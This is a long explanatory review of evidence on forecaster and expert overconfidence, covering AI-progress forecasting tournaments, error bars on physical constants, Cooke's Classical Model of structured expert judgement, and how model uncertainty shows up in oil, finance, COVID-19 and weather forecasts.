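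Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three questions asked what scores language models would reach on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. MATH contains competition mathematics, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. A fourth question asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

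| Result | Probability given by domain experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four occurring would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the domain experts'. That would be very strong evidence against the superforecasters. But the results are closely related, because a better method of training language models tends to raise scores on all of these tests. If the other three results always occurred whenever the least likely one did, the chance of all four would be 2.3% (about 1 in 43) by the superforecasters' probabilities and 8.6% (about 1 in 12) by the experts'.

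The results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65 if they are unrelated, but by less than 4 if they all depend on one development. The true figure is somewhere in between, and nobody knows exactly where. Four related surprises are therefore good evidence that the forecasters misjudged the pace of AI progress. They are much weaker evidence on whether events to which these people give 10% happen 10% of the time, because even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes be surprised, and surprises in one fast-moving field will arrive together.

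Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Experts may simply tend to expect a lot from the technologies they study.

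Across all the questions with known outcomes, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or figures that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no reliable link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so a good short-term record is little help in choosing between experts who disagree about that risk.

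Better evidence will need outcomes from more years and subjects. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and the institute has announced a panel that will repeatedly collect experts' predictions of AI progress. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) consider the lack of resolved forecasts a basic weakness of the field. Between surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the median predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

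## Scientists' error bars and the ranges experts give in formal elicitation

Physicists publish a margin of error with almost every measurement, and later measurements show whether it was wide enough. Risk analysts have built a similar record by asking specialists for ranges on questions whose answers the analysts already know. Physicists and specialists both often give ranges that are too narrow, which is called overprecision. The physicists judged the ordinary size of their errors fairly well, however, and their main mistake was to underestimate the chance of very large ones.

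### Physical constants

A measured value usually comes with a standard error, the number after the ± sign. If errors follow a bell curve, the true value lies within one standard error of the measured value 68% of the time and within two 95% of the time. Scientists can calculate part of the standard error from the scatter of repeated readings. The rest has to cover systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument, which can affect every reading in the same way. More readings don't reveal these errors, so estimating them often requires judgement.

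*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) gives the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air, and 15 years later the result turned out to be wrong by three standard errors.

Henrion and Fischhoff compared old values of physical constants with later, more precise ones. They calculated a "surprise index", the share of new values more than 2.3 old standard errors from the old value. On a bell curve this should be about 2%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that it was between about 10% and 40%.

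Measurements of the speed of light between 1875 and 1958 shifted by much more than their error bars. A dip in the measured values in the 1930s and 1940s led some physicists to propose that the speed of light was changing, as the blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) recounts. Measurements made between 1935 and 1941 agreed well with each other, but on a value 17 kilometres per second too low, so their agreement was poor evidence of their accuracy.

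Surprise indices at the lower end of the range are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem, because the later values also contain error. If the old and new values were equally precise, even correct error bars would produce an index of about 10%. If the new standard error were half the old one, the index would be about 4%.

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, largely avoided this problem by using only pairs in which the new standard error was at most a quarter of the old one. This left 340 pairs from particle and nuclear physics. Between 15% and 30% of the old values were wrong by more than two standard errors, compared with the expected 5%. About 5% were wrong by more than four, roughly 700 times the rate on a bell curve. To exclude major mistakes, Shlyakhter also left out differences of more than ten standard errors, so the full record was probably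 worse.

### Bailey's 41,000 measurements

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, extended this kind of comparison to 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey did not need to know the true values, because the method compares every pair of measurements of the same quantity. If two laboratories report x₁ and x₂ with standard errors u₁ and u₂, their disagreement is

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

For example, 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 differ by 10, and their combined standard error is 5, so z is 2.

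| Measurements | z above 1 | z above 2 | z above 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 47% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Seven physical constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 12% |
| Expected on a bell curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

In nuclear and particle physics, small disagreements between measurements were only slightly more common than the bell curve implies, but disagreements of more than five standard errors were tens of thousands of times more common. Bailey concludes that researchers in physics and medicine judge the typical size of their errors fairly accurately. A physicist's 68% range is therefore roughly right, but a range that contains 95% of the disagreements has to be about twice as wide as the bell curve implies, and calculations of one-in-a-million risks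 can't be relied on at all.

The comparisons between laboratories had the worst results, although they should have been the least biased. Several laboratories measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results, so they could not hold back a surprising result or adjust it towards the accepted value. In physics, by contrast, measurements published close together in time agreed better than those published further apart, as with the speed of light in the 1930s. Bailey thinks fully independent measurements in physics would probably disagree even more.

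Particle physicists announce a discovery only when a result is at least five standard errors from what they would otherwise expect. If errors followed a bell curve, chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a million times. But 2.4% of the comparisons in particle physics differed by at least that much, so in practice the rule is closer to the 5% standard that researchers in many other fields claim to use.

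### Errors that nobody suspected

A general tendency to understate errors cannot explain these figures. If every true standard error were 1.4 times the stated one, about 15% of pairs would differ by more than two stated standard errors, close to the 16% observed in nuclear physics. But only 0.04% would differ by more than five, compared with the actual 3.3%.

Occasional large errors fit the data much better. Suppose that the error bars are correct in 90% of comparisons, but in the other 10% an unsuspected problem makes the real uncertainty five times the stated one. Then 37% of pairs would differ by more than one standard error, 11% by more than two and 3.2% by more than five, which is close to the record in nuclear physics. However, only 0.5% would differ by more than ten standard errors, compared with 0.9% in the data, so real hidden errors probably vary more in size.

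Errors stay hidden because of how scientists look for them. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that physicists often based their error estimates on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. This reduces the scatter but also keeps any hidden bias constant, so scientists also change the conditions and see whether the result changes. In Bailey's model, they miss an error if it makes the results of these checks differ by no more than they already expect, so an error of any size can go unnoticed if it affects every check equally.

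For the first five years of the Large Electron–Positron Collider, for example, nobody considered that current leaking from the local electric railway might be affecting measurements of the Z boson's mass. The current was flowing through the accelerator's vacuum pipe and altering its magnetic field. More data would not have solved the problem. Greater precision can even make the tails heavier, because once the known errors shrink, a hidden bias that used to be negligible may amount to several standard errors.

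Six leading national laboratories did much better when they measured physical standards such as length and mass. Bailey estimates that at best about 0.1% of results will differ by more than five standard errors, which is still over a thousand times the rate on a bell curve. These laboratories share methods and regularly compare results, so they learn when they disagree. But the same laboratories had heavy tails when they measured things like the mercury in salmon, so good institutions and careful staff are not enough to prevent them. Laboratories that share methods may also share an error, which comparing their results would not reveal.

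### Cooke's method

Structured expert judgement is used for quantities that nobody can yet measure properly, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the best-known version, the Classical Model, in the 1980s and 1990s. In this model, experts are tested before their judgements are used. Calleo (2026) sets out the formulas in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

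For each quantity of interest, an expert states three values. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest, so the lowest and highest values form a 90% range. The experts also do this for a set of test questions, usually about ten, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't.

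The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst counts how often it actually fell in each one and calculates

T = 2N × sum of s × ln(s/p)

N is the number of test questions, p is the intended share for a bin, s is the actual share, and the sum covers the four bins. T is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. The statistical accuracy score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

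The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the span of all the experts' values and the true answer, and adds 10% at each end. If r is the share of this span that a bin covers, the score for the question is

sum of p × ln(p/r)

The analyst averages this over the test questions and multiplies the average by the accuracy score. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product, except that experts whose accuracy score is below a cut-off get no weight. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives this forecast the best score on the test questions.

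A hypothetical example with two members of a larger panel shows how severe the method can be. Both experts answer ten test questions, each with a span of 100 units, and centre their ranges in the middle of the span. The cautious expert's 90% ranges are 50 units wide and contain the true value on eight questions, while the confident expert's are 10 units wide and contain it on four.

| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
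| --- | --- | --- |
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| T | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Accuracy score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.003 |

The confident expert's information score is almost five times the cautious expert's, but their accuracy score is only about 1/460 as high. The cautious expert therefore gets nearly 100 times as much weight, even if the cut-off doesn't exclude the confident one.

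The accuracy score depends on both how poor an expert's calibration is and how strong the evidence of poor calibration is. If the confident expert had the same hit rate over 20 questions, the score would fall from 0.0018 to about 0.000001. With ten questions, ranges that are too wide lower the score much less than ranges that are too narrow. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, split evenly around the middle values, still scores 0.55, because a perfectly calibrated expert would expect only one miss.

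### How the experts scored

Calleo reanalysed 45 published studies from the Delft database, covering 453 experts. If the experts had been perfectly calibrated, about 5% would have had an accuracy score below 0.05, but 75% did. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later applications were statistically accurate.

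Some of these low scores may be unfair to the experts, because the calculation treats the test questions as independent when they are often related. One study, for example, asked about the number of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. In Calleo's simulations with 20 strongly related questions, up to 25% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, which is far short of 75%. When Calleo counted the published test questions as only half as many independent ones, 52.5% of the real experts still scored below 0.05.

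The accuracy score doesn't distinguish ranges that are too narrow from ranges centred in the wrong place. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, looked at overconfidence more directly, using about five thousand 90% ranges that Cooke and colleagues had collected at Delft and elsewhere. The amount of overconfidence differed significantly across studies, experts and questions.

Cooke's method needs differences between experts that are large enough to detect with a few test questions. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, compared the errors that experts' ranges implied with the errors the experts made. The variation between experts was smaller than the variation between questions, and smaller than the chance variation in the true answers. Lin and Wang therefore doubted that screening experts with test questions would achieve much.

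Some differences between experts probably reflect experience. Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students, and the teachers had better accuracy and information scores on technical questions. In the computing experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, narrower ranges cancelled the benefit of better knowledge. The teachers may have been more used to estimating the quantities they were asked about.

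These comparisons concern actual experience. Neither the experts' scores nor physicists' error bars measure how knowledgeable people felt. An expert who gave very narrow ranges may have felt especially competent, or may have misunderstood how wide a 90% range needs to be. The experts also did not choose between betting on their own judgements and betting on a lottery, so the data cannot test Heath and Tversky's claim about preferences.

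### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The simplest alternative to Cooke's method is to give every expert the same weight. In 45 early comparisons by Cooke and Goossens, Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons scored each method by the product of accuracy and information, which is the quantity Cooke's weights are based on. Cooke and Goossens also calculated that product on the same test questions they had used to set the weights, so the weights already reflected the answers.

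The answers to clients' questions rarely become available, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, scored combined forecasts on the test questions instead. They took 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined forecast on the rest, averaging over all the ways of dividing them. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with 32 when the same questions were used for both weighting and scoring. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as favourable as 26 would occur about once in a thousand times.

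This is good evidence that performance weights reflect real differences between the experts, but the advantage came from more informative forecasts. On the held-back questions, performance weights were less statistically accurate than equal weights. Averaging experts who disagree produces a wider distribution than relying on one or two of them, because the average covers all their opinions. Someone mainly worried about overconfidence could therefore reasonably prefer equal weights.

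Calleo notes that critics have also objected to the accuracy score because it is not a proper scoring rule. Unlike the Brier score, it does not guarantee that experts score best by stating what they believe. Critics have also found that the weights are sensitive to the choice of test questions. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

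Luck has a large effect on the accuracy score. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so if two such experts answer unrelated sets of questions, there is about a one-in-five chance that one will score at least five times as high as the other.

The weights are also relative, so an expert can get a high weight without being good. In a study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts who answered every test question had accuracy scores below 0.001, yet the method gave one of them 98% of the weight.

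Calleo's simulations suggest that the cut-off causes much of the trouble. Calleo scored forecasts on new questions with a proper scoring rule that does not come from Cooke's method. With the cut-off, performance weights concentrated on one or two experts and did between 1% worse and 6% better than equal weights. Without it, they spread across three or four experts and did 16% to 19% better. However, the simulated experts in each panel differed widely in quality, so performance weights could improve on equal weights by more than they would among similar experts.

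An experiment that used language models as the experts is consistent with this. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that equal averaging was competitive with Cooke's weights when all the models were strong, but that Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when some were unreliable.

None of these comparisons can show how well the weights work for the real questions. Analysts choose test questions from the experts' field that already have answers, whereas clients usually want to know about things nobody has observed. A glaciologist might give excellent ranges for last decade's ice loss and still be badly wrong about an ice sheet's collapse, because the collapse could depend on processes that played no part in last decade's melting.

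## Evidence that forecasters underestimate model uncertainty

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a model is right. A range calculated from a single model usually assumes that the model is right, so it can be too narrow even if the calculation contains no mistakes. Finance researchers have greatly underestimated how much their results depend on choices of method, and most models of COVID-19 deaths produced ranges that were too narrow. Nobody seems to have tested whether feeling competent with a model contributes to the problem.

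### What one model leaves out

Suppose two models of next year's inflation are equally likely to be right. The low model predicts 2% and the high model predicts 4%, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The total variance is

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|M)] + Var(E[Y|M])

Here Y is inflation and M is the model. The first term is the average variance within the models, which is 1. The second is the variance between their predictions, which is also 1 because each prediction is 1 point from their average of 3%. The total variance is therefore 2, and the standard deviation is 1.41 instead of 1.

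A forecaster who relies on the low model alone will give a 90% range for inflation of about 0.4% to 3.6%. That range has a 90% chance of containing the outcome if the low model is right but only a 36% chance if the high model is right, for an average of 63%. A 90% range that allows for both models runs from about 0.7% to 5.3%, which is 39% wider.

The shortfall is smaller when the forecaster has good reason to trust the model. If the low model has a 90% chance of being right, its 90% range contains the outcome 85% of the time.

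The formula covers only models that somebody has thought of. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that whatever analysts leave out of a model doesn't widen its error bars. Its example is a turkey that expects food every morning because food has always come. The turkey's confidence grows each day and is highest just before it is killed for the holiday. Varying the numbers inside a model can't reveal such an omission, and averaging several models doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing.

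### Forecasts of the price of oil

Analysts commonly search their data for the best-fitting kind of model and then proceed as if they had known all along that it was correct. They allow for uncertainty about the numbers in the model, but not about its structure. *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, Hodges and colleagues, 1987) proposed a programme of research on this problem, and *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) set out the problem at length.

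Draper cites a simulation by Adams that shows how misleading this search can be. Adams tried 114 strategies for building a statistical model on random data whose predictors were unrelated to the outcome. The p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least as good, should have averaged 0.5. Every strategy that used one of two standard methods for selecting predictors gave an average below 0.01, which would normally be taken as strong evidence of a relationship.

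Draper's main example of a forecast comes from Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum, which brought together 43 economists and energy experts in 1980 to forecast world oil prices. They ran ten leading models under twelve scenarios for factors such as supply and demand, and their report concentrated on one they considered a plausible middle case. Under that scenario, the models' average prediction for 1986 was about $39 a barrel. Draper calculates that the spread between the models' predictions implied a 90% range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13.

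On a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about $7, so the average prediction was wrong by more than three and a half standard deviations. Using ten models gave little protection, because all ten started from the same scenario. The range reflected disagreement between models but not uncertainty about the scenario or the error in each model's predictions.

The group had warned readers not to treat the middle case as a forecast, but it also concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise, not whether they would. One of the other eleven scenarios resembled what happened, so the group had considered something close to the right answer but given it almost no weight. Draper accepts that it is unfair to blame forecasters for one bad miss. The case also doesn't show how common such failures are, because a striking failure is a natural example for a paper on model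 uncertainty.

### When the argument may be flawed

Model uncertainty has a much larger effect on estimates of very small risks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The chance that the reader needs is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

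where X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it were. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001

or just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the report had been flawed.

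The same doubt hardly matters for ordinary risks, such as a 10% risk that rises by one in a million. Doubt about an argument raises an extremely low estimate, as it did for the 1% product risk in Heath and Tversky's insurance study, but it would lower an estimate extremely close to 100%.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin used an inadequate theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were skilled, knew that the stakes were high and had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15.

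Ord and colleagues use research on retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often arguments fail. This research suggests that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws should be more common than retractions, because many are never noticed. The rate may be lower in physics.

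A safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, shows how errors can build up. Physicists had calculated that the chance that the machine would produce a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they estimated.

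The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. After correcting for this, they arrived at a lower estimate of the risk, below one in a trillion per year.

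The result of the formula depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues accept is the hardest number to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in the example is two in a billion, only double the report's figure. Retractions show how often arguments fail, but not how often the feared outcome is true when an argument fails.

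Ord and colleagues therefore make a strong case that a tiny calculated probability does not capture the whole risk. They do not measure how often experts or their readers forget this, which would require evidence about what people do.

### People who know that they don't know

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, tested whether people allow for their ignorance when they estimate how something varies. For example, they asked how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia takes to get to work. The answer is uncertain because workers have different journeys and because few people know how common each length of journey is. These correspond roughly to the two terms in the variance formula. A well-calibrated person's probabilities should be more spread out than the actual journey times, because the person may be wrong about how those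 times are distributed.

In one experiment, Soll and colleagues asked 594 people recruited online about commutes, education, house prices, incomes and temperatures in randomly chosen cities. Participants used sliders to show how likely each of several ranges was, such as a commute of 20 to 30 minutes. The researchers measured how concentrated these probabilities were using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every range gets the same probability and 1 if a single range gets all of it.

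| | Average concentration |
| --- | --- |
| Probabilities people gave | 0.435 |
| Actual distribution | 0.404 |
| What people's knowledge justified | 0.238 |

To get the last figure, the researchers ranked the ranges from most to least likely, as each person judged them, then used the share of cases that actually fell in each. Someone who picks the wrong ranges as most likely gets a low figure, because their knowledge doesn't justify much confidence. On average, people overestimated the chance that the answer would fall in their favoured ranges by about 10 percentage points.

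People's probabilities were therefore about as spread out as the actual values, but not spread out enough to allow for their own errors. The match was close only on average. People judged incomes to be much more concentrated than they are (about 0.41 compared with 0.28) and temperatures to be less concentrated than they are (0.52 compared with 0.60), so they were not especially good at judging variation in any one subject.

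Some participants also learned the true median, such as the median income in the city. This made their answers more accurate, and the concentration their knowledge justified rose from 0.21 to 0.27. But the concentration of the probabilities participants gave was almost the same with or without the median, so those who knew less did not spread their probabilities more widely.

Perhaps people had not thought about how little they knew. In another experiment, Soll and colleagues tried to make this obvious by telling some of the 672 participants the most common range for three questions, then announcing that they would no longer provide it. Losing this information had no measurable effect on how widely participants spread their probabilities.

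A further experiment tested the cause more directly, with 960 participants who had all passed a mathematics quiz. Half estimated what share of people fell in the most common of five ranges, whichever that was. The other half chose the range they thought most common and stated the chance that a randomly selected person would be in it. That chance can't be higher than the share in the most common range, and it should be lower if participants had any doubt about their choice.

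People estimated the share at 42% on average, close to the actual 41%. But those who had to choose a range estimated the chance at 41% on average, when it was actually 28%. They answered almost as if they could not have chosen the wrong range.

Half of the participants also rated their confidence that they could identify the most common range. The least confident gave chances 14 points lower than the shares, which makes sense, but the most confident gave chances 15 points higher, which is a mistake whatever the true figures are. If 40% of workers are in the most common range, someone who is certain which range it is should say 40%.

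Soll and colleagues suggest that people do something like averaging their sense of how much the world varies with their confidence in their own knowledge. Doubt then lowers their probability estimates, as it should, but confidence raises them above what even perfect knowledge would justify. For example, if perfect knowledge would justify an estimate of 40%, a simple average of that and complete confidence (100%) would be 70%.

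These results come from members of the public who did an unfamiliar task for small bonuses. Soll and colleagues say that experts used to assessing risk might do better. The experiments also didn't involve formal models, so they show how people may go wrong when they combine two kinds of uncertainty, but not how often modellers make this mistake.

### The same data in 164 hands

*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about experts. In this study, 164 teams of finance researchers analysed the same 720 million trade records, covering 17 years of trading in a European share index future. Each team independently tested the same six hypotheses about how the market had changed, choosing its own measures and methods.

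One hypothesis was that market efficiency had not changed. The median estimate was a fall of 1.1% a year, but the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. The teams' reported standard errors reflected only the limited sample of trades. The median standard error was 2.5%, which alone would imply a middle half 3.4 points wide. The choice of method therefore added at least as much uncertainty as the teams reported.

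By a rough calculation, if the estimates had followed a bell curve with the same interquartile range, the 95% range from a team with the median standard error would have contained another team's estimate only about half the time. Someone who read only that team's paper would not see how much the teams disagreed. The actual estimates included some extreme outliers, one of them a rise of 74,491% a year.

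The disagreement often came from decisions that seemed harmless. Teams that measured efficiency by comparing price changes over seconds with those over minutes almost always found a decline, while about half of the analyses that compared days with months found an improvement. For another hypothesis, about clients' trading revenue, the results depended heavily on whether teams treated a growing loss as a positive or a negative percentage change. Menkveld and colleagues suspect that many teams didn't realise they were making a choice.

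The teams were also paid to predict how much the estimates would differ. Their predictions of the standard deviation were on average 72% too low, and for each hypothesis at least three quarters of the teams predicted too low a figure. The error in judgement is smaller than 72% suggests, because a few absurd estimates can greatly increase a standard deviation. However, most teams' predictions were still too low for five of the six hypotheses after Menkveld and colleagues removed the highest and lowest 2.5% of estimates.

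The exception was the share of trading done on behalf of clients, which anyone could calculate from labels in the data. The teams underestimated their disagreement on this share by only 9%, which could be due to chance. They seem to have judged disagreement fairly well when the method was obvious, but badly when it required many choices.

Inexperience does not seem to explain the spread in the estimates. The teams rated their own experience in empirical finance at 8.1 out of 10 on average, and about a third included someone who had published in a leading journal. Estimates from teams with better credentials were about as spread out as the others. The spread eventually fell by 47% after the teams received feedback from other researchers and saw the five highest-rated papers. They may have corrected mistakes or copied the same papers.

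This is the best evidence here that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from their choice of method, but it has two limits. The teams predicted how much other people's results would differ, and did not estimate how likely their own results were to be wrong. "Market efficiency" also has several reasonable meanings, so some teams were in effect answering different questions.

### Single and combined models in the pandemic

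Forecasts can also be tested against what happened. During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from universities, companies and individuals. It asked for forecasts that allowed for every way the epidemic might change, but most models depended on assumptions about how policies, behaviour and the virus would develop.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of deaths in the 50 states one to four weeks ahead. The models included an ensemble, which combined the submitted forecasts, and a simple baseline, which used the latest week's deaths as its central prediction and estimated the uncertainty from past weekly changes. The error score in the table penalises forecast ranges for missing the outcome and for being too wide, so lower scores are better.

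| Model | 95% ranges that contained the outcome | 50% ranges that contained the outcome | Error relative to the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 91% | 70% | 0.83 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

Only the first three models in the table had 95% ranges with a hit rate within five points of the target. Half of the 28 models had a hit rate below 80%. UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM's 50% ranges were too wide and its 95% ranges were slightly too narrow, so scaling them all by the same factor would not have fixed both.

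The ensemble did well partly because disagreement between models helps measure model uncertainty, the second term in the variance formula. It was rarely the most accurate model for a given forecast but was consistently among the better ones. It was also the only model that beat the baseline in every location.

Combining models worked much less well for forecasting case numbers. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 26 models. As cases began to rise in November 2020, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the actual figure for fewer than half the states and territories, even one week ahead. Similar failures followed in later waves, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, case numbers in most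 locations fell outside the ensemble's ranges at every horizon.

Case numbers are harder to predict than deaths, because deaths follow infections by several weeks and forecasters can anticipate many of them. When a new variant appears, models fitted to the previous wave can all be wrong in the same direction, so an ensemble of them has the same weakness as the ten oil models.

Both studies cover only a few waves of one epidemic, which often rose and fell at the same time in neighbouring states. They also evaluate published ranges rather than the forecasters' beliefs. A team may have published a range knowing that it depended on an assumption.

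### Newer forecasts from AI models

Cheaper computing has made it easy to run one AI weather or ocean model many times and treat the spread of results as a measure of uncertainty. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) shows that more runs do not always improve this measure. An AI model predicted weekly sea levels well at each of eight stations on the US East Coast, but its predictions of how those levels would vary together were worse than random draws from the historical record. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, more training data did not solve the problem. Anyone planning for floods in several places at once could therefore be badly misled even if every local forecast was good.

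Traditional physics-based models did not show the weakness found in that study, but they have other problems. *SimCast-S2S* (2026) compared an AI system for forecasting rainfall several weeks ahead with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Both tended to underestimate their uncertainty, producing forecasts with too little spread. Larger spread still went with larger error in both systems, so the spread was useful as a warning.

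Weather forecasters can check their ranges every day. Sarma and colleagues describe a harder case, forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). These forecasts often come from models of computing power. There are few such models, and each is usually built by a single team or person. Modellers give wide ranges for uncertain inputs, such as how much computation the human brain performs. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the inputs but not about whether computing power is the right basis for the forecast, and there have been too few relevant events to test either the inputs or that assumption.

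### From feeling competent to trusting a model

Heath and Tversky's competence hypothesis may apply to modellers. Someone who has worked with an oil-price model for years can explain its results and answer most questions about it, but may know little about the subject of an outside objection, such as the chance that a government will fall. If the hypothesis holds here, the modeller will be keen to act on the model's forecast and reluctant to bet on the objection, even when they consider both equally likely to be right.

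This is an inference, because Heath and Tversky did not study modellers. Their result concerns preferences, so it does not show that modellers misjudge probabilities. It also cannot by itself explain ranges that are too narrow, because the width of a range is part of the judgement.

In the inflation example, different errors can lead to the same choice. Suppose four forecasters can choose between a bet that pays $100 if inflation falls in the low model's 90% range and a lottery ticket with a 66% chance of paying $100. The range really has a 63% chance of containing inflation, so the lottery is better.

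| Forecaster | Chance they give the low model of being right | Chance they give the range of containing inflation | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, with no preference | 50% | 63% | Lottery |
| Trusts the model too much | 90% | 85% | Range |
| Admits the doubt but ignores it | 50% | 90% | Range |
| Accurate, but likes familiar bets | 50% | 63% | Range |

The last three forecasters would look the same to an observer who saw only their choices. Soll and colleagues' participants were most like the one who admits the doubt but ignores it. The finance teams were closer to the one who trusts the model too much, since they underestimated how much other reasonable methods would change the answer. Only the forecaster who likes familiar bets shows the effect Heath and Tversky found, and none of these studies tested for it.

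Feeling competent could affect modellers' beliefs as well as their preferences. In Soll and colleagues' experiment, people who were more confident that they knew the most common range gave higher probabilities than any amount of knowledge could justify. But the researchers measured confidence and did not vary it, so something else about the confident participants could have caused the error.

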